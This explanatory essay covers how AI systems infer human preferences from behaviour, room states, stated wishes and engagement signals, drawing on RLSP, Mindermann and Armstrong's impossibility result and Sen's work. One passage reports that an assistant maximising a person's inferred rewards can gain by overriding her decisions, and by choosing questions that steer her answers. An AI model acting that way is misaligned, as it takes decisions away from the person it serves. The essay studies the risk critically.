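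Google's model learns separate preferences for different regions, and its accuracy fell when the researchers tested one region's preferences in another. But everyone within a region shares the same weights, and Barnes and colleagues leave personalisation to future work. Ziebart and colleagues thought it would be easy to personalise recommendations by watching a single driver, and their method can learn a separate set of weights for each driver.

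One driver provides far less evidence than a city, however. If Joan takes the river road on 14 of her first 20 evenings, she may still have no preference, because someone who tossed a coin every evening would take it at least that often about 6 per cent of the time. That example involves only two roads, and learning a personal weight for every road in Nottingham would require more driving than anyone does in a lifetime.

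A more practical approach is to start with the region's weights and adjust them as a driver's own trips accumulate. Barnes and colleagues suggest a layered model along these lines. An earlier system, TRIP (2006), estimated how much extra time each driver would accept and gave preference to roads that driver had already used. It would quickly favour Joan's river road, but it could not penalise roads she disliked or recommend a similar road she had never tried.

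Joan could also tell the satnav what she likes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that asking a machine to make coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it yourself at eight for several days so that the machine can learn the habit. Saying "I like driving by the river" takes a few seconds and would help on roads she has never driven, provided the map records rivers.

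## The unbroken vase: reading preferences from a home as people left it

A household robot on its first day has not watched anyone do anything, but it can look at the rooms. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people had already arranged much of the home to suit themselves before the robot arrived. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. A vase in the middle of a busy room won't last long unless people walk round it, so an intact one suggests that Alice has been doing that.

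The idea is promising because people tend to forget to mention preferences their surroundings already satisfy. If Alice had come home to broken vases every week, she would probably have mentioned it.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking that Alice is equally likely to care about the vase or not. If she cares, she never breaks it. If she doesn't, she breaks it with probability one half each week. The vase has stood there for three weeks. A careful Alice would certainly have left it intact, while a careless one would have done so with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she cares is now

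(½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅛) = 8/9.

This depends heavily on how easily she could have broken it. If the vase stood in a corner where a careless Alice had only a one in 20 chance of breaking it each week, three weeks would raise the probability from 50 to 54 per cent. If it stood on a shelf nobody could reach, the probability would not change.

### Simulating the past

A real robot would have to compare many possible reward functions instead of two, without knowing what Alice did before it arrived. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), adapts the maximum-entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning. The Pittsburgh researchers used whole taxi routes, whereas RLSP uses only the final state.

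It assumes that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived and, as in the driving model, that she was more likely to choose better actions. For a reward function with weights θ, the probability of the present state s₀ is

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ),

where the sum runs over every sequence of events that ends in s₀. To find the probability of one such past, the algorithm takes the chance that Alice would choose each action under θ and the chance that the action would have the effect it had, and multiplies them all together. It then adjusts θ to make the present state more probable, while favouring weights that seemed plausible beforehand, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. If θ gives broken vases no penalty, Alice tramples the vase in many of the possible pasts, and those pasts don't lead to the room the robot sees. A penalty makes them rarer, so the intact vase becomes more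 probable.

The learned reward function usually assigns its highest reward to the present state, so a robot that followed it alone might never move. The researchers therefore add the learned reward to the reward for the stated task, which is weighted by a number λ.

### Vases, trains and apples

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds, giving it the relevant features and the rules by which the world changes. They compared it with three other methods. One followed the stated reward literally. Another added a penalty for any change in the features the robot found on arrival. The third, relative reachability, penalised actions that made other states harder to reach, such as breaking something beyond repair.

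| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no stated task | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the task mentions the train | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
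| Train needs a battery, and the task omits the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never passed | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The robot that penalised change immediately broke the toy train to keep it in place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position because it didn't help explain the state of the room. In the apple test, RLSP found two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and picked more.

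In the battery test, one of Alice's two spare batteries was gone and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run and also that she disliked having batteries around, because the evidence could not distinguish between the two preferences. The robot did the right thing, but with a different toy it might have thrown the batteries away.

RLSP failed with the vase far from Alice's route. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about it and walked through it. The simple rule of leaving unmentioned things alone would have saved it. RLSP also saved it when the researchers did not tell the robot where Alice had started, because the robot then considered routes where she would have had to avoid the vase.

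In these worlds, walking on a carpet leaves no mark, so the final state shows little about whether Alice minds people doing it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that shows wear. If that carpet lies on a route to the goal and is still pristine, people have presumably been walking around it. A robot can therefore infer a preference from a room only if ignoring the preference would have left the room looking different.

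It also needs a rough estimate of how long people have been acting there. When RLSP was set to assume too short a past, it learned little, because one or two actions could have served many goals. When it was set to assume too long a past, it learned what to avoid but misjudged what Alice wanted done. Picking two apples in a few minutes suggests that she wants apples, but picking only two in a whole season suggests that she hardly cares about them. A robot that finds a half-stripped wall would need to know whether the owner started on it last weekend or gave up three years ago.

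### Working backwards without a list of pasts

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a tiny world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with neural networks that start from the observed state and predict what came just before it, one step at a time. The algorithm, Deep RLSP, runs backwards for several steps, then runs forwards from that point as if the person had its current estimate of the reward function. It compares the features of the two runs and adjusts the reward to bring them closer. If the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase is intact in the backward run and broken in the forward one, so the algorithm lowers the reward for breaking vases. Deep RLSP also learns its own features, but it still needs a simulator of the world.

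The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated moving bodies instead of homes, with mixed results. From ten moments of a two-legged figure running backwards, it learned to score 7,917 on average, compared with 13,361 for a program trained on the true reward. A cruder method, which rewarded resemblance to the observed moments, scored 12,829. But at balancing a pendulum, Deep RLSP scored 335 out of 1,000 and the cruder method scored only 3. Deep RLSP also learned from a single moment to balance the figure on its front leg, though it sometimes fell over. The cruder method didn't learn anything similar.

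These moments included the position and speed of every joint, and the algorithm looked back at most ten steps. A kitchen shelf has no such record of movement, and its contents may have built up over twenty years.

### Robots that put things away

Recent work on home robots mostly predicts where a person would put an object from where that person has put others, without simulating the past. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people arrange household objects online, in settings such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. Each person arranged six sets of objects in the same setting. A model could then use five of those arrangements, and the objects already placed in the sixth, to decide where the remaining objects should go.

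The best method, which used the language model GPT-4, put 59 per cent of objects where the person had put them. A method that used only the current scene placed 37 per cent correctly in familiar settings and 31 per cent in new kinds of setting. This suggests that an AI can learn much less from one look at a room than from a record of how its owner has arranged it before. But the scene-only method did not use a large language model, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Another GPT-4 method, which used one past arrangement and ignored the current scene, scored 44 per cent.

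A perfect score may be impossible, because people are inconsistent. One participant put the peanut butter in different places on different occasions. When 108 online raters compared the methods' arrangements with a person's earlier ones, they tolerated most differences but objected to irrelevant items in easy-to-reach places.

Copying the average household would not work well either. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange the same objects in a kitchen and a living room. The average overlap between two people's layouts was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, or agreement on about four objects in ten. People agreed more in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22). A planner that used people's questionnaire answers about their priorities and their placements from an earlier task matched 40 to 90 per cent of the later placements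 of four selected participants. It did worst for someone who rated all the priorities about equally.

*When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robots that look for lost things. In blind comparisons, people favoured personalised guesses mainly for objects with no fixed place, while general habits remained a good guide to objects that most people keep in the same spot. A robot could therefore assume that the milk is in the fridge, but learn where a particular household tends to leave its keys.

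In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) raised the score on Ramachandruni and Chernova's test to 61 per cent. A small model trained separately on each person's arrangements decided where most objects went and passed the 23 per cent it was unsure about to a language model. They also built a harder test with whole rooms, in which the robot should leave some objects alone. Their system made the right decision 39 per cent of the time overall, and it left alone only 47 per cent of the objects it should not have placed. A language model invented the users in this test, so the figures are better evidence of how hard the task is than of how well a robot would serve real people.

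A robot can also use what people are doing at the time. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026), a vacuum cleaner sent camera images of a living room to GPT-4o, which worked out what the people there were doing and whether cleaning would disturb them. The researchers judged the system successful overall, but they tested it in only one room.

One of Collin and Ayub's invented users keeps everything on low and middle shelves because the higher ones are out of reach. A real participant in Fashae and colleagues' study also mentioned height when explaining why the spice jars belonged in a drawer. A robot that copies such a layout will usually please its owner. But if it infers that the owner likes low shelves, it may keep filling them even when it could easily fetch things from the top shelf.

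### When a room shows what people could manage

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that if Bob has been too busy to tidy a room, the mess does not show how clean he would like it to be. They add that their model assumes one person, while several people usually shape a home. A family's living room may be a compromise that no one in the family would have chosen. A home also changes with the family's circumstances, so a dining table covered in revision notes in May is poor evidence of how they like to eat. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system aligned to a snapshot of preferences may misrepresent longer-term commitments.

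The vase was informative because it would probably have broken if nobody had taken care. A house in January gets cold if nobody heats it. A warm house is therefore good evidence that someone wants warmth, since someone is paying to heat it, but a cold house is much weaker evidence that anyone wants to be cold.

Ruth, who sleeps with her window open, might have a neighbour, Frank, whose bedroom is also at 12°C. She pays for heating and lets some of it out of the window, while his radiators are off. He may like a cold room or be unable to afford a warm one, and the temperature can't show which, because both explanations predict 12°C. If RLSP treated turning up the heating as free, it would learn that Frank likes the cold. A better model would include the price of gas and his income, but it would then show only that he needed the money more for something else.

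### Wants that shrink to fit

Frank's case is harder if he has stopped minding. He might say sincerely that 12°C suits him and that he likes a quiet evening with one plate to wash. Both could be settled tastes, or he may have given up on warmth when the bills rose and on company when his friends stopped visiting.

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in his 1983 book "Sour Grapes". The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his mind without noticing, and only because the grapes are out of reach. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less. As a test, he suggested that if someone is free to do a thing and free not to do it, necessity cannot explain why they want to do it. Ruth passes this test because she could shut her window tonight and have a warm bedroom,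 but Frank does not if he is poor.

The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against measuring people's welfare by how satisfied they are. He cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were much less likely than widowers to report being ill or in indifferent health, although widows were an especially deprived group. Sen thought this was because the widows had learned to expect little. An AI that relied on their answers would have given their health a low priority.

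Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed Sen's approach, described malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they did not think their situation was unhealthy and did not protest about it. Afterwards they demanded water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Their preferences changed once they learned that something better was possible, which is some evidence that they had been content because they didn't know this.

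Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that an AI guided by such preferences could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. For example, a robot that learned from homes where women did the cooking might keep giving the pans to women.

The usual reply is that overriding these preferences is paternalistic. Everyone's tastes develop within limits, including Ruth's, and if that were enough to discredit them, an AI could ignore anything anyone wanted. An outsider is also likely to be most suspicious of the preferences she doesn't share. The philosopher Uma Narayan wrote about a community of veiled women in Old Delhi who disliked some things about the veil and valued others. She argued that outsiders who see such women as dupes overlook the bargains the women have knowingly made.

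This reply is persuasive against forcing people to change, but less so against giving them more options. Sen and Nussbaum both want governments to secure what people are able to do and leave the choice to them, so that someone with plenty of food remains free to fast. Frank's heating controller could similarly tell him about a fuel grant and leave the thermostat alone. If he likes the cold, hearing about the grant would waste a minute of his time, while turning up the heating would give him an uncomfortable night and a bill to pay.

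### Separating choice from constraint

The most useful evidence is what Frank does when money is no longer a constraint. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and a grant then pays for all his gas in January. The chance that he turns the heating up might be one in ten if he likes the cold and eight in ten if he was short of money. If he does turn it up, the probability that money was the reason rises to 8/9, the same figure as in the example of Alice's vase.

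If he leaves the heating off, the same figures give an 82 per cent probability that he prefers the cold. But a man who has gone without heating for years may leave it off from habit, or because he doesn't want to get used to something he will lose in February. If a man who was short of money had a six in ten chance of leaving it off for such reasons, the probability that Frank prefers the cold would be only 60 per cent. So we would learn more if he turned the heating up than if he left it off.

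Timing can help too. A taste for cold rooms should not depend on the date, so if he heats the house for a week after his pension arrives and then stops, he is probably running out of money. Sitting next to the radiator at his daughter's house would also suggest that he doesn't prefer the cold.

With his agreement, someone could heat the house for free for two weeks and then ask whether he preferred it warm or cold. He would be answering from experience, as San Francisco's parents did, though the two weeks might also give him a new preference. Someone could also invite him to a few meals to learn whether the single plate means he likes eating alone. If he felt free to refuse, his responses would be better evidence than any number of quiet evenings.

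Little of this evidence is in the house. A controller would need data on Frank's bank balance, his pension and his visits to his daughter, and he might reasonably prefer a cold bedroom to sharing all that with a heating system.

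## Why behaviour alone cannot show what someone wants

Suppose Nora cooks from scratch every evening, although ready meals from the shop downstairs would feed her just as well for the same money. She may enjoy cooking, or she may want only the food and cook out of habit. A household assistant that had watched her for years could predict tonight's dinner equally well under either explanation. But if it took over the cooking, it could be doing her a favour or taking away something she enjoys, depending on which explanation is true.

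The tests of Frank's cold bedroom relied on the assumption that he would probably turn the heating up if he wanted warmth and could afford it. That kind of assumption is doubtful for Nora, because she may not be doing what she wants.

### One behaviour, several explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour can settle such a question by itself. They describe a person with two components. One is a reward function, R. The other is a planner, p, which is the process, with all its errors and habits, that turns R into actions. Together they produce a policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

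p(R) = π.

An observer can see at most how a person acts in each situation (π), and many combinations of what the person wants (R) and how they turn wants into actions (p) produce the same π. Suppose Nora is forgetful and often salts the soup twice. Someone with a good memory who likes salty soup could behave the same way.

| Planner | Reward function | Resulting picture of Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Nora does, 0 for anything else | She wants everything she does, including the extra salt |
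| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Nora does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always does it anyway |
| Ignores rewards and does what Nora does | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Chooses sensibly but forgets about the salt | High for cooking and for soup salted once | She enjoys cooking and makes mistakes |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour. Nora's friends would probably give the last one, but an assistant that relied on her behaviour alone would have no reason to prefer it. It might salt her soup twice on purpose, keep her out of the kitchen, or conclude that nothing it did could matter to her.

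A planner that ignores rewards and does what Nora does will reproduce her behaviour under any reward function, so her behaviour cannot rule out any of them. Mindermann and Armstrong combine this with an earlier theorem about regret, the gap between the best result someone could have had and the result they get. They show that whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function consistent with everything Nora has done.

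Opposite wants can produce the same action in believable people too, not just in a woman who hates everything she does. A longer version of the paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), has an appendix about a poker game. A woman holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent, Bob, is playing as if he has that pair. She calls, which means matching his bet. If she wants the money, she is trusting the odds that he doesn't have the pair. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she is trusting his confident manner as a sign that he does. Her two possible reward functions for this hand are exact opposites, and in both cases she acts sensibly given what she believes.

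If the player were a computer program, someone could read its code to see whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. This would work only if the labels in the code described accurately what the code does, and a human brain has no such labels.

### Why more data does not help

Joan's commute was ambiguous too, but her trips to the supermarket could help separate her love of the river from her dislike of losing time. This is possible because the maximum-entropy model assumes a fixed link between her wants and her choices, in which she takes better routes more often. Mindermann and Armstrong drop that assumption. They also suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

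Seeing what Nora does on holiday could help the assistant tell whether she enjoys cooking or cooks from habit. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. In a rented flat, a woman who enjoys cooking would cook on six evenings in ten, and a woman who cooks from habit would do so on only two, because the habit depends on her own kitchen. If Nora cooks on the first evening, the probability that she enjoys it rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

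This is good reasoning, but it relies on a theory of habit. If habits survive a change of kitchen and the second figure is also six in ten, we learn nothing from the holiday. Psychologists can study how habits work, but they first have to make another assumption about which actions are habits and which express a want, perhaps by trusting what people say about themselves.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

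Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. We might expect this principle, Occam's razor, to rule out the stranger accounts of Nora.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million zeros has a short description length because a short program can print 0 a million times, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the string.

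Suppose the shortest program that generates all of Nora's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit her can also generate her behaviour, given one extra instruction to apply the planner to the rewards. If this instruction takes 50 bits, every fitting pair must be at least 9,950 bits long, because a shorter pair plus the instruction would be a program of under 10,000 bits. The planner that ignores rewards comes very close to this minimum, since it needs only the 10,000-bit program and a few bits to set every reward to zero. The pairs in which Nora wants everything or hates everything are also short. They need only the same program, a rule that scores an action by whether Nora would take it, and a rule that picks the highest or lowest score.

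A realistic account of Nora has to reproduce the same behaviour and also identify which parts of it are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this takes a lot of extra information. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers (the last digits of people's social security numbers) changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to include details like these. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person's answers may change with the order of the questions.

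Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that every reasonable account is long. They cannot prove it, because a precise definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the original problem. But they do prove that an account and its reverse have nearly the same length, because reversing both the planner and the rewards takes only a couple of minus signs. So even if Nora enjoys cooking in the shortest account, there is an almost equally short one in which she hates it and always fails to avoid it.

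The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the character "0" stood for the truth about Nora, but they would have to know the truth already. Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the strange accounts about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three strange accounts, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one in which Nora wants nothing on weekdays and, at weekends, wants everything she does.

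In practice, anyone building an assistant would sensibly assume that people don't systematically act against their own wishes. This assumption rules out the worst explanations of their behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether Nora enjoys cooking, because a reasonable person might cook out of either enjoyment or habit.

### Sen on choice and preference

Economists were arguing about a similar gap decades earlier. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in classical models of utility, people's choices follow from their preferences, whereas revealed preference theory starts with the choices. Amartya Sen, who wrote about the widows near Calcutta, examined the relation between choice and preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and returned to it for the next twenty years.

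In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Amartya Sen objected that economists give each person a single ranking of preferences. They expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise what she thinks should happen and describe what she does. Sen wrote that someone with no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

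Sen also distinguished sympathy from commitment, as *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes. If Nora cooks for an elderly neighbour because his enjoyment makes her happy, she acts from sympathy. If she would rather watch television but believes she owes him a proper dinner, she acts from commitment, and her cooking is not evidence that she enjoys it. It would also be wrong to treat her cooking as a habit she wants to break.

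Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as her aims or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two. By the usual tests she is inconsistent, because the presence of a second apple should not make her prefer the first apple to nothing. But she is only being polite by not taking the last one.

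In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, the guest could have a sensible planner and a reward function that includes manners, or a muddled planner and a reward function that includes only fruit. So Sen had already seen that we can't tell from someone's choices alone which of them are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong's later result makes this precise and shows that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

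Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, describes a modern defence of the theory. Its supporters say Sen's arguments don't undermine it, because the theory never ruled out people having motives. This seems fair if an economist only wants to forecast how many onions Nora's street will buy, but an assistant deciding whether to replace her dinners has to know why she buys onions.

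### Assuming particular mistakes

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No observation of behaviour can supply these assumptions. One way to obtain them is to list some known human errors and have the learner infer which ones explain a person's actions.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer preferences from behaviour while allowing for false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and a walker values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. From home, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, so the doughnut counts as 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 and the meal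 as 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7. She sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts as 6 and the meal, now two steps away, as 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in and eats a doughnut.

A learner that assumes people choose rationally, apart from random errors, will infer that someone who stops at a doughnut shop prefers doughnuts. The learner that Evans and colleagues built compares many combinations of tastes, beliefs and degrees of impatience, and gives more weight to those that make the observed route likely. It can also infer that someone is taking a long detour round the shop because she knows she would give in.

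The researchers compared the learner's conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants saw a walker who had gone to the café twice before and now either ended up at the doughnut shop or took the detour. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the walker had given in to temptation or had avoided it. In another experiment, participants weren't shown the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. These more often involved a preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open. The learner's three leading explanations for each route matched the participants'.

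In the last experiment, a walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the detour. The learner gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 participants also thought she did. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but with a margin of error of seven points either way, the participants may have been evenly split. The experiments also used human judgement as the standard of success, so they show that the learner shares some of people's assumptions about each other, not that it finds out what anyone wants. Evans and colleagues say that future work needs other standards.

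The method also assumes that the walker's real preference is given by the value of each meal before discounting, so the plan she made at home counts for more than what she wanted at the shop door. Most people would probably agree with this about doughnuts, but they might not agree about someone who plans to go running every Sunday and each time stays in bed with a novel.

A person's errors can help a learner infer what they want, if the learner knows what those errors are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would move away from a dangerous hole whichever reward they preferred, so a learner could not infer their preference from their movements. An over-optimistic person would take the risk and head for the reward they value more, which would reveal their preference.

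But the list of possible errors has to include the one the person made. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that accounted only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Similarly, a learner with no model of habit would have to attribute Nora's cooking to taste, a mistaken belief or chance.

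### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn how a person plans, instead of choosing a list of biases themselves. The impossibility result rules this out without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

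The researchers tested both versions on simulated people who moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some misjudged risks and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half the simulated people also made random errors. Each version inferred the rewards, and the researchers then calculated what share of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect by relying on those inferences.

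| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume that people choose better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but this depended almost entirely on the extra assumption of a rational starting point. The version without that assumption was nearly useless at finding rewards, yet it was better at predicting behaviour. When the simulated people made no errors, it predicted 72 per cent of their moves on new maps, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a rational planner. A system can therefore become better at predicting someone while learning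 almost nothing about what they want.

The flexibility also had a drawback, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the simulated people made no random errors, an exact planner that assumed rationality did better than either learning method, even if those people had one of the biases. The exact planner did very badly with some of the people who made random errors. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle course between assuming known biases and learning them, and acknowledge that they tested no real people.

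To use their method on Nora, the assistant would need some tasks in which her aims are obvious. When she hunts for her keys, she presumably wants to find them, and if she always starts with the same drawer although the keys are never there, she may tend to act out of habit. The assistant could then allow for that tendency when it interprets her cooking. But people may follow habit in one task and be flexible in another, and Shah and colleagues concede that it is a strong assumption that a person's biases are the same across many tasks.

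### Borrowing people's judgement

Stuart Russell has questioned how much the impossibility result matters in practice, because people guess what others want all the time and their guesses often agree. For example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and it would be ridiculous to suggest that he was trying to lose and failed.

Armstrong agrees about Kasparov, but says he has played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes won by accident. An observer cannot tell the two cases apart from the moves alone, and has to know that a champion wants to win a public match with $700,000 at stake and that a father may want to encourage his child. Since the impossibility result applies to people as well as machines, Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching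 behaviour.

A machine could use the same assumptions, but people only partly share them. A 1984 study that Mindermann and Armstrong cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People can also agree and still be wrong if, for example, all Nora's friends believe she loves cooking because they have never heard her complain.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes giving the person the final say, so that something counts as a bias only if she would agree to call it one. If Nora says she is in a rut and would like to be free of the cooking, the assistant can treat the habit as a mistake. If she says she is fond of the habit, the assistant should leave it alone, even if she doesn't much enjoy chopping onions.

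This seems the best default for a matter as private as dinner, because an assistant that decides for itself what counts as a mistake has a reason to interfere. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that a system that maximises a person's inferred rewards can gain by overriding her decisions whenever she is not fully rational. Asking her makes overriding her harder to justify, but the assistant chooses the questions. "Are you tired of cooking every night?" and "Would you miss cooking?" may get different answers from the same woman in the same week. To limit this danger, the proposal would have the system rely partly on data it could not have influenced, such as her behaviour over the past year, but it would still have to interpret that behaviour.

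Armstrong later suggested taking the missing assumptions from language models, which have picked them up from human writing. He gave GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's, a description of Kasparov making a poor chess move and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered yes when the opponent was Deep Blue and there was a large prize, but when the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her.

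Two questions about a famous chess player are only an illustration, but the idea is promising. It also shows a way around the result, which applies to learners that have only behaviour to go on. A language model has also read millions of people's explanations of behaviour. Those explanations are full of normative assumptions, and training adds more. When someone repeated Armstrong's questions, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback gave the same answers, but the original version gave a huge range of unhelpful ones. The people who gave the feedback had presumably helped to decide what counted as a sensible reading of someone's motives.

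A language model could make a reasonable first guess about Nora, because it was probably trained on many accounts of people who cook for pleasure and people who are sick of it. But those accounts describe other people and, as with the pooled driving data, what is true of most of them may not be true of her. The model could improve its guess by also using what Nora says about her evenings.

### From one value to another

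Even an assistant that interpreted every action correctly would know only what Nora wanted in situations she had already faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He has never met French president Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He inferred this from other things the cousin must value, such as his health, rather than from the cousin's behaviour towards scorpions.

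De Font-Reaulx argues that a machine could make the same kind of inference, because people value many things as means to others. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help, she will probably value having the vaccine. The inference also works in reverse, from the vaccination to her wish to avoid flu. He gives the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes.

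Here r(o) is the value of o in itself. The impact of o on another outcome is the expected value of that outcome if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't happen, according to the person's beliefs.

Suppose a good dinner is worth 10 to Nora and a bad one 0. She believes that cooking gives her a good dinner 95 per cent of the time and a ready meal only 60 per cent. Cooking then has an impact of 9.5 − 6 = 3.5 through the dinner alone, so she might cook every night without enjoying it. If she came to believe that ready meals were just as good, this impact would fall to zero. Any remaining value of cooking would have to come from r(o) or from some other effect, such as pleasing her neighbour.

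The formula helps because it separates reasons that a single score for "cooking" would combine. If the assistant knows why Nora values one thing, it can predict how she will feel about a new oven or a recipe box. But it needs to know her beliefs and start with some values it has already identified correctly. De Font-Reaulx relies on prior knowledge about people to interpret their actions, so his method also needs normative assumptions. He leaves open what a machine should do when a want depends on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless.

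The method works best for things that matter because of their consequences. Almost everyone wants to stay healthy, so it is easy to predict that they will want to avoid scorpions. But people often value ways of living for their own sake. If Ruth likes cold air on her face and Nora likes the smell of frying onions, those preferences may not follow from anything else they value. The formula doesn't derive them either, because it takes r(o) as given.

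## Feeds that learn from clicks

Social media feeds are probably the largest attempt so far to learn from behaviour how people want to spend their time. The companies that run them can record every like, reply and pause, as well as which posts a person scrolled past. If watching people were enough to learn what they enjoy, feeds should be very good at learning this.

### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens the app, a program collects posts they might see and predicts what they would do with each one. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting a post, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes.

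Twitter became X in July 2023, and in January 2026 the company released the code for a new version. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, it replaced hand-designed features with predictions from a model derived from Grok-1, a language model. The notes in xAI's *x-algorithm* give the scoring rule, which amounts to

score = w₁P(like) + w₂P(reply) + w₃P(repost) + …

Each P is the predicted chance that the person will take that action, and each w is the weight the company gives the action. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes a similar method of ranking posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, such as by liking or saving them.

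The weight a feed gives each action can affect its ranking as much as the predicted chance that a user will take that action. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics relayed one interpretation of Twitter's 2023 code, in which a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. Suppose Owen has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it. He has a 2 per cent chance of liking a post that insults his football team and a 1 per cent chance of replying. Counting only likes and replies, the photograph scores 0.077 and the insult 0.28. The insult ranks higher, although Owen is five times as likely to like the photograph.

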